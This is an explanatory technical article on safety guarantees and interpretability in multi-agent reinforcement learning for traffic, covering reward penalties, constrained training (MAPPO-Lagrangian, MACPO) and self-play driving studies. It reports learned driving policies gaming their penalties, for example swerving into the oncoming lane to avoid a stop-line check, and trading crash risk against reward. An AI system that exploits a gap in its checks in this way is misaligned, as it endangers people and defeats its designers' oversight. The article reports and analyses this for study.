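# Interpretability and Safety Guarantees in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Transport

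## What is multi-agent reinforcement learning, and what would safety and interpretability mean for it in transport?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several decision makers, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In transport, the agents may be traffic signals, variable speed-limit signs, connected cars or drones. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into an action. In current practice, the policy is usually a neural network with many thousands of numerical parameters. MARL is appealing for transport because real transport systems rarely have only one decision maker, as Donatus, Ter and Udekwe (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems*.

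Anyone who wants to put such a system on a public road needs to know whether the agents can cause a collision (safety guarantees) and whether a person can find out why they acted as they did (interpretability). Each term has several meanings, and a method that satisfies one meaning may not satisfy the others.

### One car learns

In one example, two connected cars, A and B, approach a junction from different roads. The junction has room for one vehicle at a time. Each car is 60 metres away, drives at 10 metres per second and broadcasts its position and speed by radio. For now, only A learns, and B is part of A's environment.

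The state is everything that bears on what happens next: both cars' positions and speeds, the grip of the road. A's observation is the part of the state that its sensors and radio deliver, perhaps late or with an error. Ten times a second A takes an action: accelerate, hold speed or brake. The designer attaches a number to each step, the reward. It might be −0.1 for every tenth of a second that passes, +10 for clearing the junction and −100 for a collision. Training aims at the highest expected return, the sum of rewards from now on,

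$$G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k R_{t+k+1},$$

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

An untrained policy acts more or less at random. Engineers therefore run it through many thousands of crossings in a simulator, where a crash harms nobody, and after each batch they adjust the parameters θ so that actions which turned out better than expected become more probable. "Better than expected" has an exact meaning, the advantage: $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$. The direction of the adjustment is the policy gradient,

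$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\right].$$

If braking 20 metres before the junction has an advantage of +4, the adjustment pushes the policy towards braking there twice as strongly as an advantage of +2 would. The policy is called the actor, and a second network, the critic, estimates $V$. The procedure discourages collisions through the −100 penalty but does not forbid them.

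### Two cars learn at once

When B learns too, the standard description is a Markov game: a set of $n$ agents, a shared state, a set of actions for each agent, and a rule $P(s'\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_n)$ for the next state. Each agent $i$ has a reward $R_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_n)$. Both the next state and the rewards depend on the joint action, which combines the actions all agents take at one moment. For example, accelerating is a good action for A if B brakes, but a disastrous one if B also accelerates. If all agents share one reward and each sees only its own observation $o_i$, the model is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Schmidt, Brosig and colleagues (2022) argue in *An Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that mobility mostly fits this cooperative case, since everyone wants to arrive unharmed.

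The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two cars with three actions each have nine joint actions, while twenty signals with four phases each have $4^{20}$, about 1.1 trillion. Schmidt and colleagues note that a single central policy for a large network would be impossible to train. It would also need every agent's observations at every moment. Agents that learn separately avoid these problems, but each agent's environment keeps changing as the others learn.

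The usual compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution, the most common of the three main arrangements according to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024). During training, the critic may use the full state, $V(s)$, because a simulator can supply it, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. Each actor uses only its own observation, $a_i\sim\pi_i(\cdot\mid o_i)$. The critic can use the extra information because it is not needed at execution time, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. Once A is on the road, therefore, no component on board has access to the full state that the critic used in training.

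Agents of the same type often share parameters, meaning that each runs a copy of the same network. Training is faster because every copy's experience improves that network, and Schmidt and colleagues add that the copies can still behave differently, since their observations differ. But if A and B arrive at the junction in perfect symmetry and their observations match, two copies of a deterministic policy must choose the same action, so both cars go or both wait. The cars need a tie-breaker, such as a vehicle number in the observation or a random draw.

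Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) is a widely used algorithm of this type. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, describe the cycle. The agents run their current policy in the simulator and store observations, actions, states and rewards. With the help of the central critic, the algorithm estimates an advantage $\hat A_i$ for every stored action. It then compares the new policy with the old one through the ratio $\rho_i=\pi_\theta(a_i\mid o_i)/\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_i\mid o_i)$ and maximises the average of

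$$\min\left(\rho_i\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\right),$$

plus a small bonus for keeping the policy varied. Suppose the old policy braked with probability 0.50, braking had a positive advantage and ε is 0.1. The expression grows until the new probability reaches 0.55 and is flat after that, so there is nothing to gain from a larger jump on the same data. The critic is then fitted to the observed returns, and the agents collect a fresh batch. Yu and colleagues recommend an ε below 0.2 and suspect that small steps help because each agent's partners then change less between rounds.

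The evidence comes from four sets of games. In the card game Hanabi with five players, agents with a central critic averaged 23.04 points, against 20.75 for agents whose critic saw only local observations. In the StarCraft battles, the two versions did about equally well. All the tasks were cooperative and had discrete actions. The win rates, scores and returns show that the algorithm learns well, but they don't establish that it is safe on a road.

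### What the agents control in transport

Traffic signals and speed-limit signs act on whole streams of vehicles. A signal agent typically chooses the next phase every few seconds, within fixed minimum green and amber times, and a speed-limit agent changes its sign less often. Most of their mistakes cause delays, such as when a queue spills back into the previous junction. More serious mistakes include dropping the limit too abruptly, which can cause hard braking in dense traffic, and giving two conflicting streams a green light, which can cause a crash. Signal cabinets normally contain a separate device to prevent conflicting greens.

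Connected cars choose their own acceleration, steering or lane several times a second. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels nearly 14 metres each second, so one bad decision can injure people before any operator could step in.

Drones and small aircraft choose speed, heading and height. The learned policy usually makes decisions at a slower pace than the onboard autopilot, which keeps the aircraft level. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the altitude corridor $z_{\min}\le z_t\le z_{\max}$ as a typical limit, with terrain below it and airspace that the drone may not enter above it. A collision threatens people on the ground as well as the aircraft. Stopping is also harder in the air than on the road, where a car can brake and stay still. A hovering drone drains its battery, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop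 in flight.

### Three strengths of safety claim

"The cars are safe" can mean quite different things. Let $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ be the set of states in which A and B are less than 2 metres apart, let $c(s_t)$ be 1 in such a state and 0 otherwise, and let a crossing last $H$ steps. The weakest claim limits the expected cost to a budget $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t c(s_t)\right]\le d.$$

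A stronger claim limits the probability that anything goes wrong during the crossing to a bound δ:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi\left[\,s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}\ \text{for some } t\le H\,\right]\le\delta.$$

The strongest allows no violation at any step:

$$s_t\notin S_{\text{unsafe}}\quad\text{for all } t\le H.$$

The first two are closely related. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows that the probability of any violation is at most the expected number of violations. With no discount (γ = 1), a budget of 0.01 therefore means that at most one crossing in a hundred contains an unsafe step. The argument fails with a discount because later violations add less to the cost. At γ = 0.99, a violation at step 100 adds only about 0.37. Even without a discount, a budget of 1 or more puts no useful limit on the probability, since every crossing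 could contain a violation.

The expected cost also doesn't show how violations are distributed across crossings. One policy might produce a single unsafe step in one crossing out of 100, and another might produce 100 unsafe steps in one crossing out of 10,000. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and costs are not discounted, both policies have an expected cost of 0.01 per crossing, but the first has 100 times as many crossings with a violation. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) points out that methods which limit expected cost often struggle to enforce a bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

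Probability claims also need checking, because some apply to a single step and not to the whole journey. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) require each constraint to hold at each step with probability at least $p$. If $p$ = 0.999 and the steps are independent, this still allows a violation in about 9.5% of crossings that last 100 steps, or ten seconds of driving in the example.

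How strict a safety constraint should be depends on the damage a violation would cause. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard limits for cases where one violation is catastrophic, such as a car collision, and accepts soft limits where the system can recover, as it can from slight speeding. Hard limits need accurate models and tend to make the system cautious. Wachi and colleagues likewise observe that stricter constraints usually lower the reward. They also distinguish safety during training from safety after it. For agents that learn only in a simulator, safety after training is what matters, but safety during training matters too if they keep learning in traffic.

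### Safety is not liveness

If A and B both stop at the junction and wait for ever, they satisfy all three claims. What they lack is liveness. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, use the classical pair of definitions: safety means that something bad never happens, liveness that something good eventually does. With $\mathbf{x}(t)$ for the joint state of all agents, $\mathcal S$ for the safe set and $g_i$ for agent $i$'s goal,

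$$\text{safety: } \mathbf{x}(t)\in\mathcal S\ \text{ for all } t\ge 0,\qquad \text{liveness: } \lim_{t\to\infty}x_i(t)=g_i\ \text{ for each } i.$$

A recording of one collision disproves a safety claim, but no finite recording of two stationary cars can disprove a liveness claim, because the cars might move later. Engineers therefore add a deadline, such as "both cars clear the junction within 30 seconds", so that a recording can disprove the claim.

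Deadlock occurs in practice. In one navigation study that Garg and colleagues review, a reward for reaching the goal was enough when there were fewer than three agents, but with ten agents 1.6% ended in deadlock. Garg and colleagues also distinguish limits that one agent can check alone, such as its own top speed, from limits on the joint state, such as the minimum distance between cars A and B, which neither car controls alone.

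### Three senses of interpretability

Suppose A braked and a passenger, an engineer or an investigator wants to know why. If A's policy is interpretable, they can find the reason by reading the policy itself. For example, if the policy is a small decision tree with a branch such as "if B is nearer to the junction and the gap is under 3 seconds, brake", an engineer can read that branch before the car drives and look for situations the tree handles badly.

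A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to describe a neural network's behaviour after training, without changing the network. The explanation might be that B's distance mattered most to the decision to brake. Its value depends on its fidelity, which is how closely it matches what the network does. A simplified model that agrees with the network in 98% of situations may still disagree with it in every case where two cars arrive together.

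An auditable record stores what A observed, which action the policy proposed, which action the car carried out and whether another component changed it, with timestamps that investigators can line up with B's. The record can be complete even if nobody understands the network, so it doesn't explain the car's behaviour by itself. Investigators still need it when the policy is perfectly readable, because reading the policy can't tell them whether B's radio message arrived before A entered the junction.

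### What makes a statement a guarantee

A guarantee is a statement with a proof that it holds for every run that meets stated assumptions. A million simulated crossings without a collision would be impressive evidence, but they sample only situations the simulator produces. A proof can also concern averages or probabilities, but an individual crossing may still end in a collision.

A small guarantee of the strongest kind is possible at the junction. Suppose at most one car at a time can hold a reservation, which it keeps until it has cleared the junction, and a car without one starts braking at least 15 metres before the entry. If no car exceeds 10 metres per second, the brakes respond within half a second and they slow the car by at least 5 metres per second squared, a car travels at most 5 metres before the brakes respond and 10 more before it stops. It therefore never enters without a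 reservation, and the two cars are never in the junction together, whatever actions their neural networks output. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second squared, and it would need 30 metres to stop. The proof would still be correct, but the guarantee would not apply because the road no longer meets its braking assumption.

Brunke and colleagues state that guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure of the formal problem. Garg and colleagues accordingly grade methods on whether a guarantee exists in theory and whether its assumptions hold in practice. In their table, shields and safety filters, which check or correct the agents' actions, meet both criteria. Training under a cost limit meets only the first, and training on reward alone meets neither.

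## Why do the standard algorithms offer neither a guarantee nor a readable decision?

Schmidt and colleagues ended their 2022 review of multi-agent reinforcement learning for mobility with a list of open problems. The first was that almost all current algorithms lack explicit provisions for safety and interpretability, which they considered a real risk when the agents are vehicles or drones. They grouped the twenty algorithms in their overview by how the agents cooperate, since some exchange messages, some share a critic and some learn alone. None of the groups is based on limits on what an agent may do. Researchers had extracted safe policies from trained networks in simpler settings, but Schmidt and colleagues knew of no success in complex multi-agent control.

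In 2025, Donatus and colleagues still counted safety among the major barriers to deployment in transport. They too classify algorithms by how agents coordinate and learn. The 2022 diagnosis on safety therefore still held for the algorithms that most projects start from. Remedies exist, but they are added to algorithms such as MAPPO, whose objective has no term that distinguishes a collision from any other loss of reward.

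### A collision penalty is a price

Suppose car A can merge into a tight gap now or wait for a wider one. Merging now saves time worth 5 points, and in 0.4% of cases it leads to a crash that costs 1,000 points. The expected gain is

$$5-0.004\times 1000=+1,$$

so a policy that maximises expected return merges, and it crashes about once in 250 merges. Better training doesn't help, because a better-trained policy collects that +1 more reliably.

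For a gain $g$ and a penalty $C$, merging raises A's expected reward whenever the crash probability is below $g/C$. That threshold is 0.5% for a penalty of 1,000 and 0.05% for a penalty of 10,000. No finite penalty reduces it to zero, and a very large one can stop A from merging at all. At 1,000,000 points, merging is worthwhile only when the risk is below 0.0005%, and dense traffic may never offer a gap that safe. The problem is worse early in training. If A still crashes in one merge out of ten, each attempt is worth about −100,000 points, and the policy gradient pushes A towards waiting, which avoids crashes, long before it has practised enough to merge well.

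Designers therefore add rewards with the opposite effect. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, give their simulated cars a small reward for driving along the lane at more than 2.5 metres per second, and they report that it helps to avoid gridlock. Their treatment of red lights shows how delicate the balance is. In their simulator, each waypoint earns 1 point, the penalty for running a red light is between 0 and 1 point, and the discount factor is 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds. For an agent with 2 points to collect beyond the junction, a ten-second wait lowers their value by about 3%, or 0.07 points, and a two-minute wait lowers it by about 33%, or 0.66 points. If the penalty is 0.5, waiting is the better choice in the first case and running the light is better in the second. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore capped red phases at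 ten seconds in training. They found that the trained policy also waited at longer red lights, although nothing in the reward ensures this, and they attribute the behaviour to the policy reacting only to the present situation.

A penalty also applies only to the events that the simulator detects. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, with a penalty for crossing a stop line while the light is red. The line spans only the lane that enters the junction. They inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and found that in about 16% the car had swung into the oncoming lane and driven round the line. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA, unlike the training penalty, also penalises a car that has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction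 when the light turns red.

### The other agents keep changing

For agent $i$, with $a_{-i}$ for the actions of all the others, the probability of the next state depends on the other agents' policies:

$$P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\prod_{j\ne i}\pi_j(a_j\mid o_j).$$

The road and the physics, $P$, stay the same during training, but every update changes the policies $\pi_j$. Suppose B gives way to A in 99.8% of cases. Entering first is then worth $5-0.002\times1000=+3$ to A, so A learns to enter first. B then learns that giving way delays it, and starts doing so in only 99% of cases. Entering first is now worth −5 to A, although A's policy has not changed. A safety test of A therefore applies only to the version of B used in the test.

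Schmidt and colleagues point out that agents which learn independently therefore lose the guarantee that learning will converge. Giving a central critic all agents' actions makes its environment more stable, but the researchers judge that such training scales poorly to the many agents in signal control, where independent learning is the obvious choice. Convergence would not be enough for safety anyway, because two policies can converge on taking the merge worth +1.

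### A shared reward hides who caused the crash

Suppose ten cars share one reward. Car A enters the junction without right of way and hits car B, which was braking as it should, and all ten receive −100. The next update makes A's acceleration less probable, but also B's braking and whatever a car two streets away was doing. These errors tend to average out over many crossings, but until then the updates also discourage good behaviour.

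Credit assignment methods estimate each agent's share of the team's reward. The COMA algorithm compares the reward with what the team would have received if one agent had taken a default action. If A had braked, there would have been no crash, so A is assigned the full 100 points. If the crash would still have happened had B acted differently, B is assigned none. The method fails when three cars enter together and any two of them would collide. Replacing one car's action still leaves the other two to crash, so no car is assigned any blame. Schmidt and colleagues describe a variant that uses Shapley values, a concept from cooperative game theory. It averages a car's contribution over all subsets of the group and would assign each of the three cars 33.3 points, but the number of subsets doubles with every added agent.

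Other algorithms learn to split the team's value into one value per agent. The simplest, the value decomposition network, assumes that the team's value is the sum of the agents' values. Suppose the team at the junction earns 10 points if one car goes and the other waits, −100 if both go and −1 if both wait. If the team's value were a sum, "both go" and "both wait" would have to add up to the same total as the two mixed cases, but the first total is −101 and the second is 20. A successor, QMIX, allows any combination in which the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises. It still cannot represent the junction exactly when the cars see nothing that breaks the tie, because going is the better action for one car only if the other waits. The error therefore occurs in the kind of situation where two cars can collide. The same problem arises when several agents share a safety cost instead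 of a reward. Even perfect attribution would only tell each agent how much its own mistakes hurt the team.

### Conditions that training never produced

A neural network turns any input of the right format into an action, even an input unlike anything in its training, and by default its output doesn't indicate that the action is a guess. Sisask and colleagues encountered this problem when they moved policies from their own simulator to CARLA, where steering and acceleration follow more complicated dynamics. At first the cars steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress. The transfer began to work only after the researchers multiplied each car's steering and acceleration during training by hidden random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Even then, the policy sometimes stopped halfway through tight turns although there was room to finish. The researchers suspect that training on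 the Tartu map had not prepared it for such turns.

Random variation of this sort widens the range of conditions a policy can handle, but only along the dimensions that designers chose to vary. Many designers have left out large parts of real traffic. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of obstacles to using reinforcement learning for traffic signals, cites a count of 160 papers, of which only three included anything other than private vehicles and one included pedestrians. Schmidt and colleagues add that agents trained only in simulation can encounter events they were not prepared for, such as an emergency vehicle or a manual intervention, and that most simulators assume perfect radio links without delay.

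### The network's output contains no reasons

The driving policy of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues has about 3 million parameters. It outputs twelve probabilities, one for each combination of four changes in forward acceleration and three in sideways acceleration. If braking gets a probability of 0.9, that number depends on the whole calculation, and no parameter stands for "give way to the car on the right". An engineer who wants to know why the car brakes has to run experiments on the network.

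Cusumano-Towner and colleagues deleted the surrounding road users one at a time and measured how much the output changed. The actor and the critic sometimes responded to different vehicles. A car speeding towards a queue at a red light could lower the critic's estimate without changing the action, because the policy had no way to reduce the danger. The critic's estimate is therefore a poor guide to why the actor chose an action.

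Watching the cars drive can be just as misleading, because cars that avoid collisions may not have learned to give way correctly. Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenes in which one car approached on a main road and another from a side road with a stop line, timed so that they would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road yielded in 59% of the scenes, even though it had priority. When Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines from the policy and repeated the test, the yielding changed in only one scene. The test therefore gave no evidence that the stop lines played any part in how the cars avoided each other.

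### What a traffic authority would need

Unreadable policies for traffic signals cause administrative problems as well as physical ones. Chen and colleagues knew of no deployed signal controller based on reinforcement learning in 2022, and they consider regulatory and safety risk central to the reason. An authority has to show that a signal plan complies with standards such as a minimum green time, and its engineers need to audit and adjust the plan. Deep networks with complicated inputs make both tasks harder. Yet researchers rarely discussed safety or interpretability, and reviews more often left them for future work.

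The rules an agent must comply with are also not always clear-cut. In the United States, a federal manual sets standards for signals but leaves the length of the yellow phase and of the all-red interval after it to "engineering judgement", and states add their own recommendations. Chen and colleagues suggest building such requirements into the agent's set of available actions. An agent whose shortest available green is seven seconds cannot choose five, whatever its network computes. However, this method can enforce only rules about a single signal's timing.

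Much of the safety work that Chen and colleagues found changed the reward. One group penalised predicted rear-end conflicts, another used a statistical model of crash risk, and a third penalised emergency braking. These additions may well reduce crashes, but the agent can still trade a penalty against other rewards. Chen and colleagues noted that nobody had yet applied constrained optimisation to signal control, and they expected it to give firmer theoretical guarantees. They also found a few attempts to replace or explain the network, but little work on whether these met users' needs.

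### The argument from scale

One can accept all of this and still doubt that explicit constraints are needed. Human drivers aren't proven safe either, and a guarantee covers only situations that meet its assumptions. A policy trained on nearly every situation in simulation, including encounters with reckless drivers, might be safer in practice than one that follows a short list of formal rules. The best evidence for this view comes from Gigaflow, the simulator that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built at Apple.

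Gigaflow trains by self-play, without human driving data. Every road user, from pedestrian to lorry, runs a copy of the policy being trained. Up to 150 of them share a world, and 38,400 worlds run in parallel. One training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The maps contain only 136 kilometres of road, which random stretching and mirroring turn into 128 variants.

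The variety comes from the other drivers. Each agent draws its own reward weights at random, so some are barely penalized for a collision or for running a red light, and a few will drive against the traffic. An agent can observe its own weights but not other agents' weights or destinations. Up to 5% of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake hard for no reason. The policy has to cope with all of these behaviors. The effect of scale is clearest in a test where several lanes merge into one. After 100 million training steps the cars crashed, after 10 billion some merged but not reliably, and after 100 billion all of them merged without incident, so the earlier failures came from too little training rather than a flaw in the method.

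Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested one policy on three outside benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best specialised systems on each. In a long test among copies of itself, it drove an average of more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years, between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). They cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States, and one crash of any recorded kind per 24,800 kilometres in a study of San Francisco. If the simulated rate carried over to the road, the policy would make driving much safer without any formal constraint. A million cars each driving 12,000 kilometres a year would have about 4,000 incidents, compared with about 14,500 reported crashes at the national human rate.

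However, the long test had gentler conditions than training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues removed the random disturbances from the vehicles' motion, reduced the traffic to 50 agents per world and let the policy decide fifteen times a second instead of about three. They also made every vehicle appear 10 centimetres larger on each side, which adds a margin. Most importantly, they gave every driver the highest collision penalty used in training, so the test included no careless drivers. Results from Sisask and colleagues suggest that this may matter considerably. In their training data, 49% of collisions involved a vehicle with a collision weight in the lowest tenth of the range, although only about 19% of random pairs would include one. The other vehicle's weight made little difference, so one careless driver is apparently enough to make a collision more likely.

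The policy's incident rate is higher on the benchmarks with recorded traffic. In Waymax, a simulator that starts from real traffic scenes, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. After examining each one, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. But each scene lasts eight seconds, so the test covers just 98 hours of driving, or one such collision in about 20 hours. This is not a rate for ordinary journeys, because the scenes include many merges and difficult turns, and faulty perception data or erratic behaviour by other vehicles contributed to the five collisions. Even so, the gap between 20 hours and 17.5 years shows how strongly an incident rate depends on the other road users.

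Later papers reach similar conclusions. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies may be unable to coordinate safely with people, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) that they often overfit to the model's own behaviour. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a smaller policy trained for about 63 simulated years, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The policy collided in 1.0% of nine-second scenes when driving among copies of itself and in 2.7% when driving among replayed human drivers. It was at fault in 2.1% of the scenes with replayed drivers. Those drivers cannot react to the policy, which makes the test harsh, but counting only at-fault collisions partly corrects for this.

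Cornelisse and colleagues then fitted a second network to 30 minutes of human driving and penalised the policy for deviating from it. At-fault collisions fell to 0.7%, but off-road driving rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. The policy's 60 years of practice had not achieved this reduction in collisions, because copies of one policy can agree on conventions that no human shares.

It is also unclear how much of Gigaflow's success comes from scale. *CaRL* (2025) reports a score of 93.1 on one of the three benchmarks, against Gigaflow's 93.8, with a thousandth of the data and a similar amount of computing. Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce Gigaflow's results and reached a driving score of about 30 out of 100 on CARLA's standard test routes, where Gigaflow scored 93. This is weak evidence against the importance of scale, since their networks were a tenth of the size and the better of their two policies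 had only 57 years of driving experience. That policy collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's but broke traffic rules far more often. Agents in self-play seem to learn to avoid collisions more readily than they learn to obey traffic rules.

Gigaflow shows that a policy trained on reward alone can have a very low incident rate in simulation, so a policy without a constraint is not necessarily dangerous. But that rate is an average over one simulated population of drivers, and it sets no upper limit on the incident rate at any particular junction. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that claims about the physical world must wait until someone has transferred such a policy to real vehicles with real sensors. Training at this scale has also not made the policy's decisions easier to read.

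Sisask and colleagues want to put their policy on the streets of Tartu. They plan to train larger models for longer, but they also see a need to teach the traffic code explicitly, and they do not yet know how to do this for some rules. For example, they have found no general algorithm for determining whether a car has yielded at a stop line. Without one, a designer cannot penalise failures to yield or set a limit on them.

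## Can safety limits be written into the training?

In constrained training, the designer sets a limit on the average number of violations, such as collisions, instead of a fixed penalty for each one. This still requires a simulator that can count violations.

### From a price to a budget

A constrained Markov game is a Markov game with the weakest of the three safety claims built in, a budget $d$ for the expected cost. The cost $c(s,\mathbf a)$ may now depend on the joint action $\mathbf a$ as well as the state. The task is to find the joint policy π that solves

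$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,\mathbf a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,\mathbf a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

Policy gradients work on a single objective, so most algorithms fold the limit into the reward with a multiplier λ that may not fall below zero. The result is the Lagrangian,

$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d).$$

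If a policy exceeds the budget, raising λ can make this expression arbitrarily low, so that policy can't attain the maximum. If a policy stays within the budget, the lowest value over λ is $J_R(\pi)$. The best policy within the budget therefore solves both problems.

For a fixed λ, maximising the Lagrangian is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r-\lambda c$. The new element is that λ changes during training. The derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to λ is $d-J_C$, and a step downhill gives

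$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big).$$

Suppose λ is 0.5, the step size η is 0.1, the budget is 1 and the latest batch of simulated runs had an average cost of 3. The new multiplier is 0.5 + 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.7, so the agents now receive a larger penalty for each violation. If the average cost then falls to 0.5, the multiplier drops to 0.65.

In the merging example, car A gained 5 points by taking a tight gap and crashed in 0.4% of cases. Suppose the reward no longer includes a collision penalty, and the budget allows one crash per 1,000 gaps. A car that always merges crashes four times per 1,000 gaps, so the multiplier λ rises to 1,250, where merging is worth 5 − 1,250 × 0.004 = 0. A always merges if λ is below that value and always waits if it is above. The best policy within the budget merges at random in a quarter of cases. Kushwaha and colleagues note that optimal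 policies for constrained problems may need to randomise like this. They also warn that agents can break the limit during training while λ is still too small, and learn slowly if it starts too large.

### MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) presents two algorithms for teams of agents that share a reward. Each agent has its own costs and budgets, and its immediate cost depends on the state and its own action. Other agents affect its later costs by changing the state. For example, a car that runs a red light may endanger nobody at once, but it can disturb the traffic and create a hazard later.

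The simpler algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, keeps MAPPO's clipped objective and replaces the advantage with

$$\hat A_i^{\lambda}=\hat A_R-\lambda_i\,\hat A_{C,i},$$

where $\hat A_R$ measures how much an action improves the team's reward and $\hat A_{C,i}$ how much it adds to agent $i$'s expected cost. Say that braking has a reward advantage of −1, because it loses time, and a cost advantage of −3. With λ = 0.2 the sum is −0.4 and braking becomes less probable. With λ = 0.5 it is +0.5 and braking becomes more probable.

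The agents update one after another in random order. The multiplier resets to zero at each agent's turn, and in the experiments it then had five steps to grow. If each step added 0.2, as in the first example above, it would reach 1 before returning to zero for the next round. Gu and colleagues concede that five steps can be too few early in training. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the algorithm needs little computing time on most of the challenging tasks but does not guarantee hard constraints.

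Multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO) aims higher. It extends constrained policy optimisation, a single-agent method that searches for the best new policy within a small distance of the old one, the trust region, and within the budget. With several agents, a change that is safe for one may push another over its budget. Gu and colleagues therefore bound the effect of all the changes on agent $i$'s cost:

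$$J_C^i(\bar\pi)\le J_C^i(\pi)+L^i(\bar\pi^i)+\nu\sum_{h=1}^{n}D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^h,\bar\pi^h),\qquad \nu=\frac{4\gamma\max|A_C^i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the new joint policy, and $L^i$ uses the old policy's data to estimate how agent $i$'s own change affects its cost. The last term adds up the changes in all the agents' policies. Each change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, at the state where it is largest. In each round, the agents update their policies one at a time in random order. Each agent looks for the policy that adds most to the team's reward, given the updates already made, but limits its change so that no agent's bound exceeds its budget.

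Gu and colleagues prove that under this procedure the expected reward never falls and every agent's expected cost stays within its budget in every round. The proof assumes exact advantages for all states and joint actions, and a starting policy that already meets the budgets. If the starting policy is unsafe, the permitted distance can be negative, and then no update qualifies.

The permitted steps are also very small. With γ = 0.99 and cost advantages no larger than 1, ν is 39,600. If an agent is 0.5 below its budget and $L^i$ is zero, the agents' policies may change by a combined KL divergence of about 0.0000126. If one agent used this whole allowance, it could raise its probability of braking from 0.50 to about 0.5025, whereas a single MAPPO update with ε = 0.1 can raise it to 0.55.

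The version that Gu and colleagues ran relaxes most of this. It limits the average KL divergence over sampled states instead of the largest one, treats reward and cost as linear near the current policy, and estimates everything from simulated runs. If an update exceeds the cost budget, the next step reduces cost and ignores reward. The theorem does not cover these approximations. For the single-agent forerunner, Kushwaha and colleagues give a bound on the overshoot, $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$, where δ is the limit on the average KL divergence and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and $\epsilon_C$ = 0.1, the bound is 140. The real overshoot may be far smaller, but a guarantee that cost will not exceed 141 on a budget of 1 is of little use to an engineer.

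The experiments were more encouraging than the bounds. Gu and colleagues tested MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on simulated robots that had to avoid marked danger areas, with different agents controlling different limbs. Both algorithms started from unsafe policies, soon brought the safety cost close to zero and kept it there, while MAPPO and two other unconstrained algorithms heavily violated the limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO. None of the tasks involved vehicles, and each agent had its own safety cost.

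### Why a shared cost is hard to divide

A collision between two cars has a single shared cost, which an algorithm can't split into a sum of one cost per car for the same reason that it couldn't split the team's reward at the junction. Kushwaha and colleagues therefore treat how to divide collision limits among agents as an open problem.

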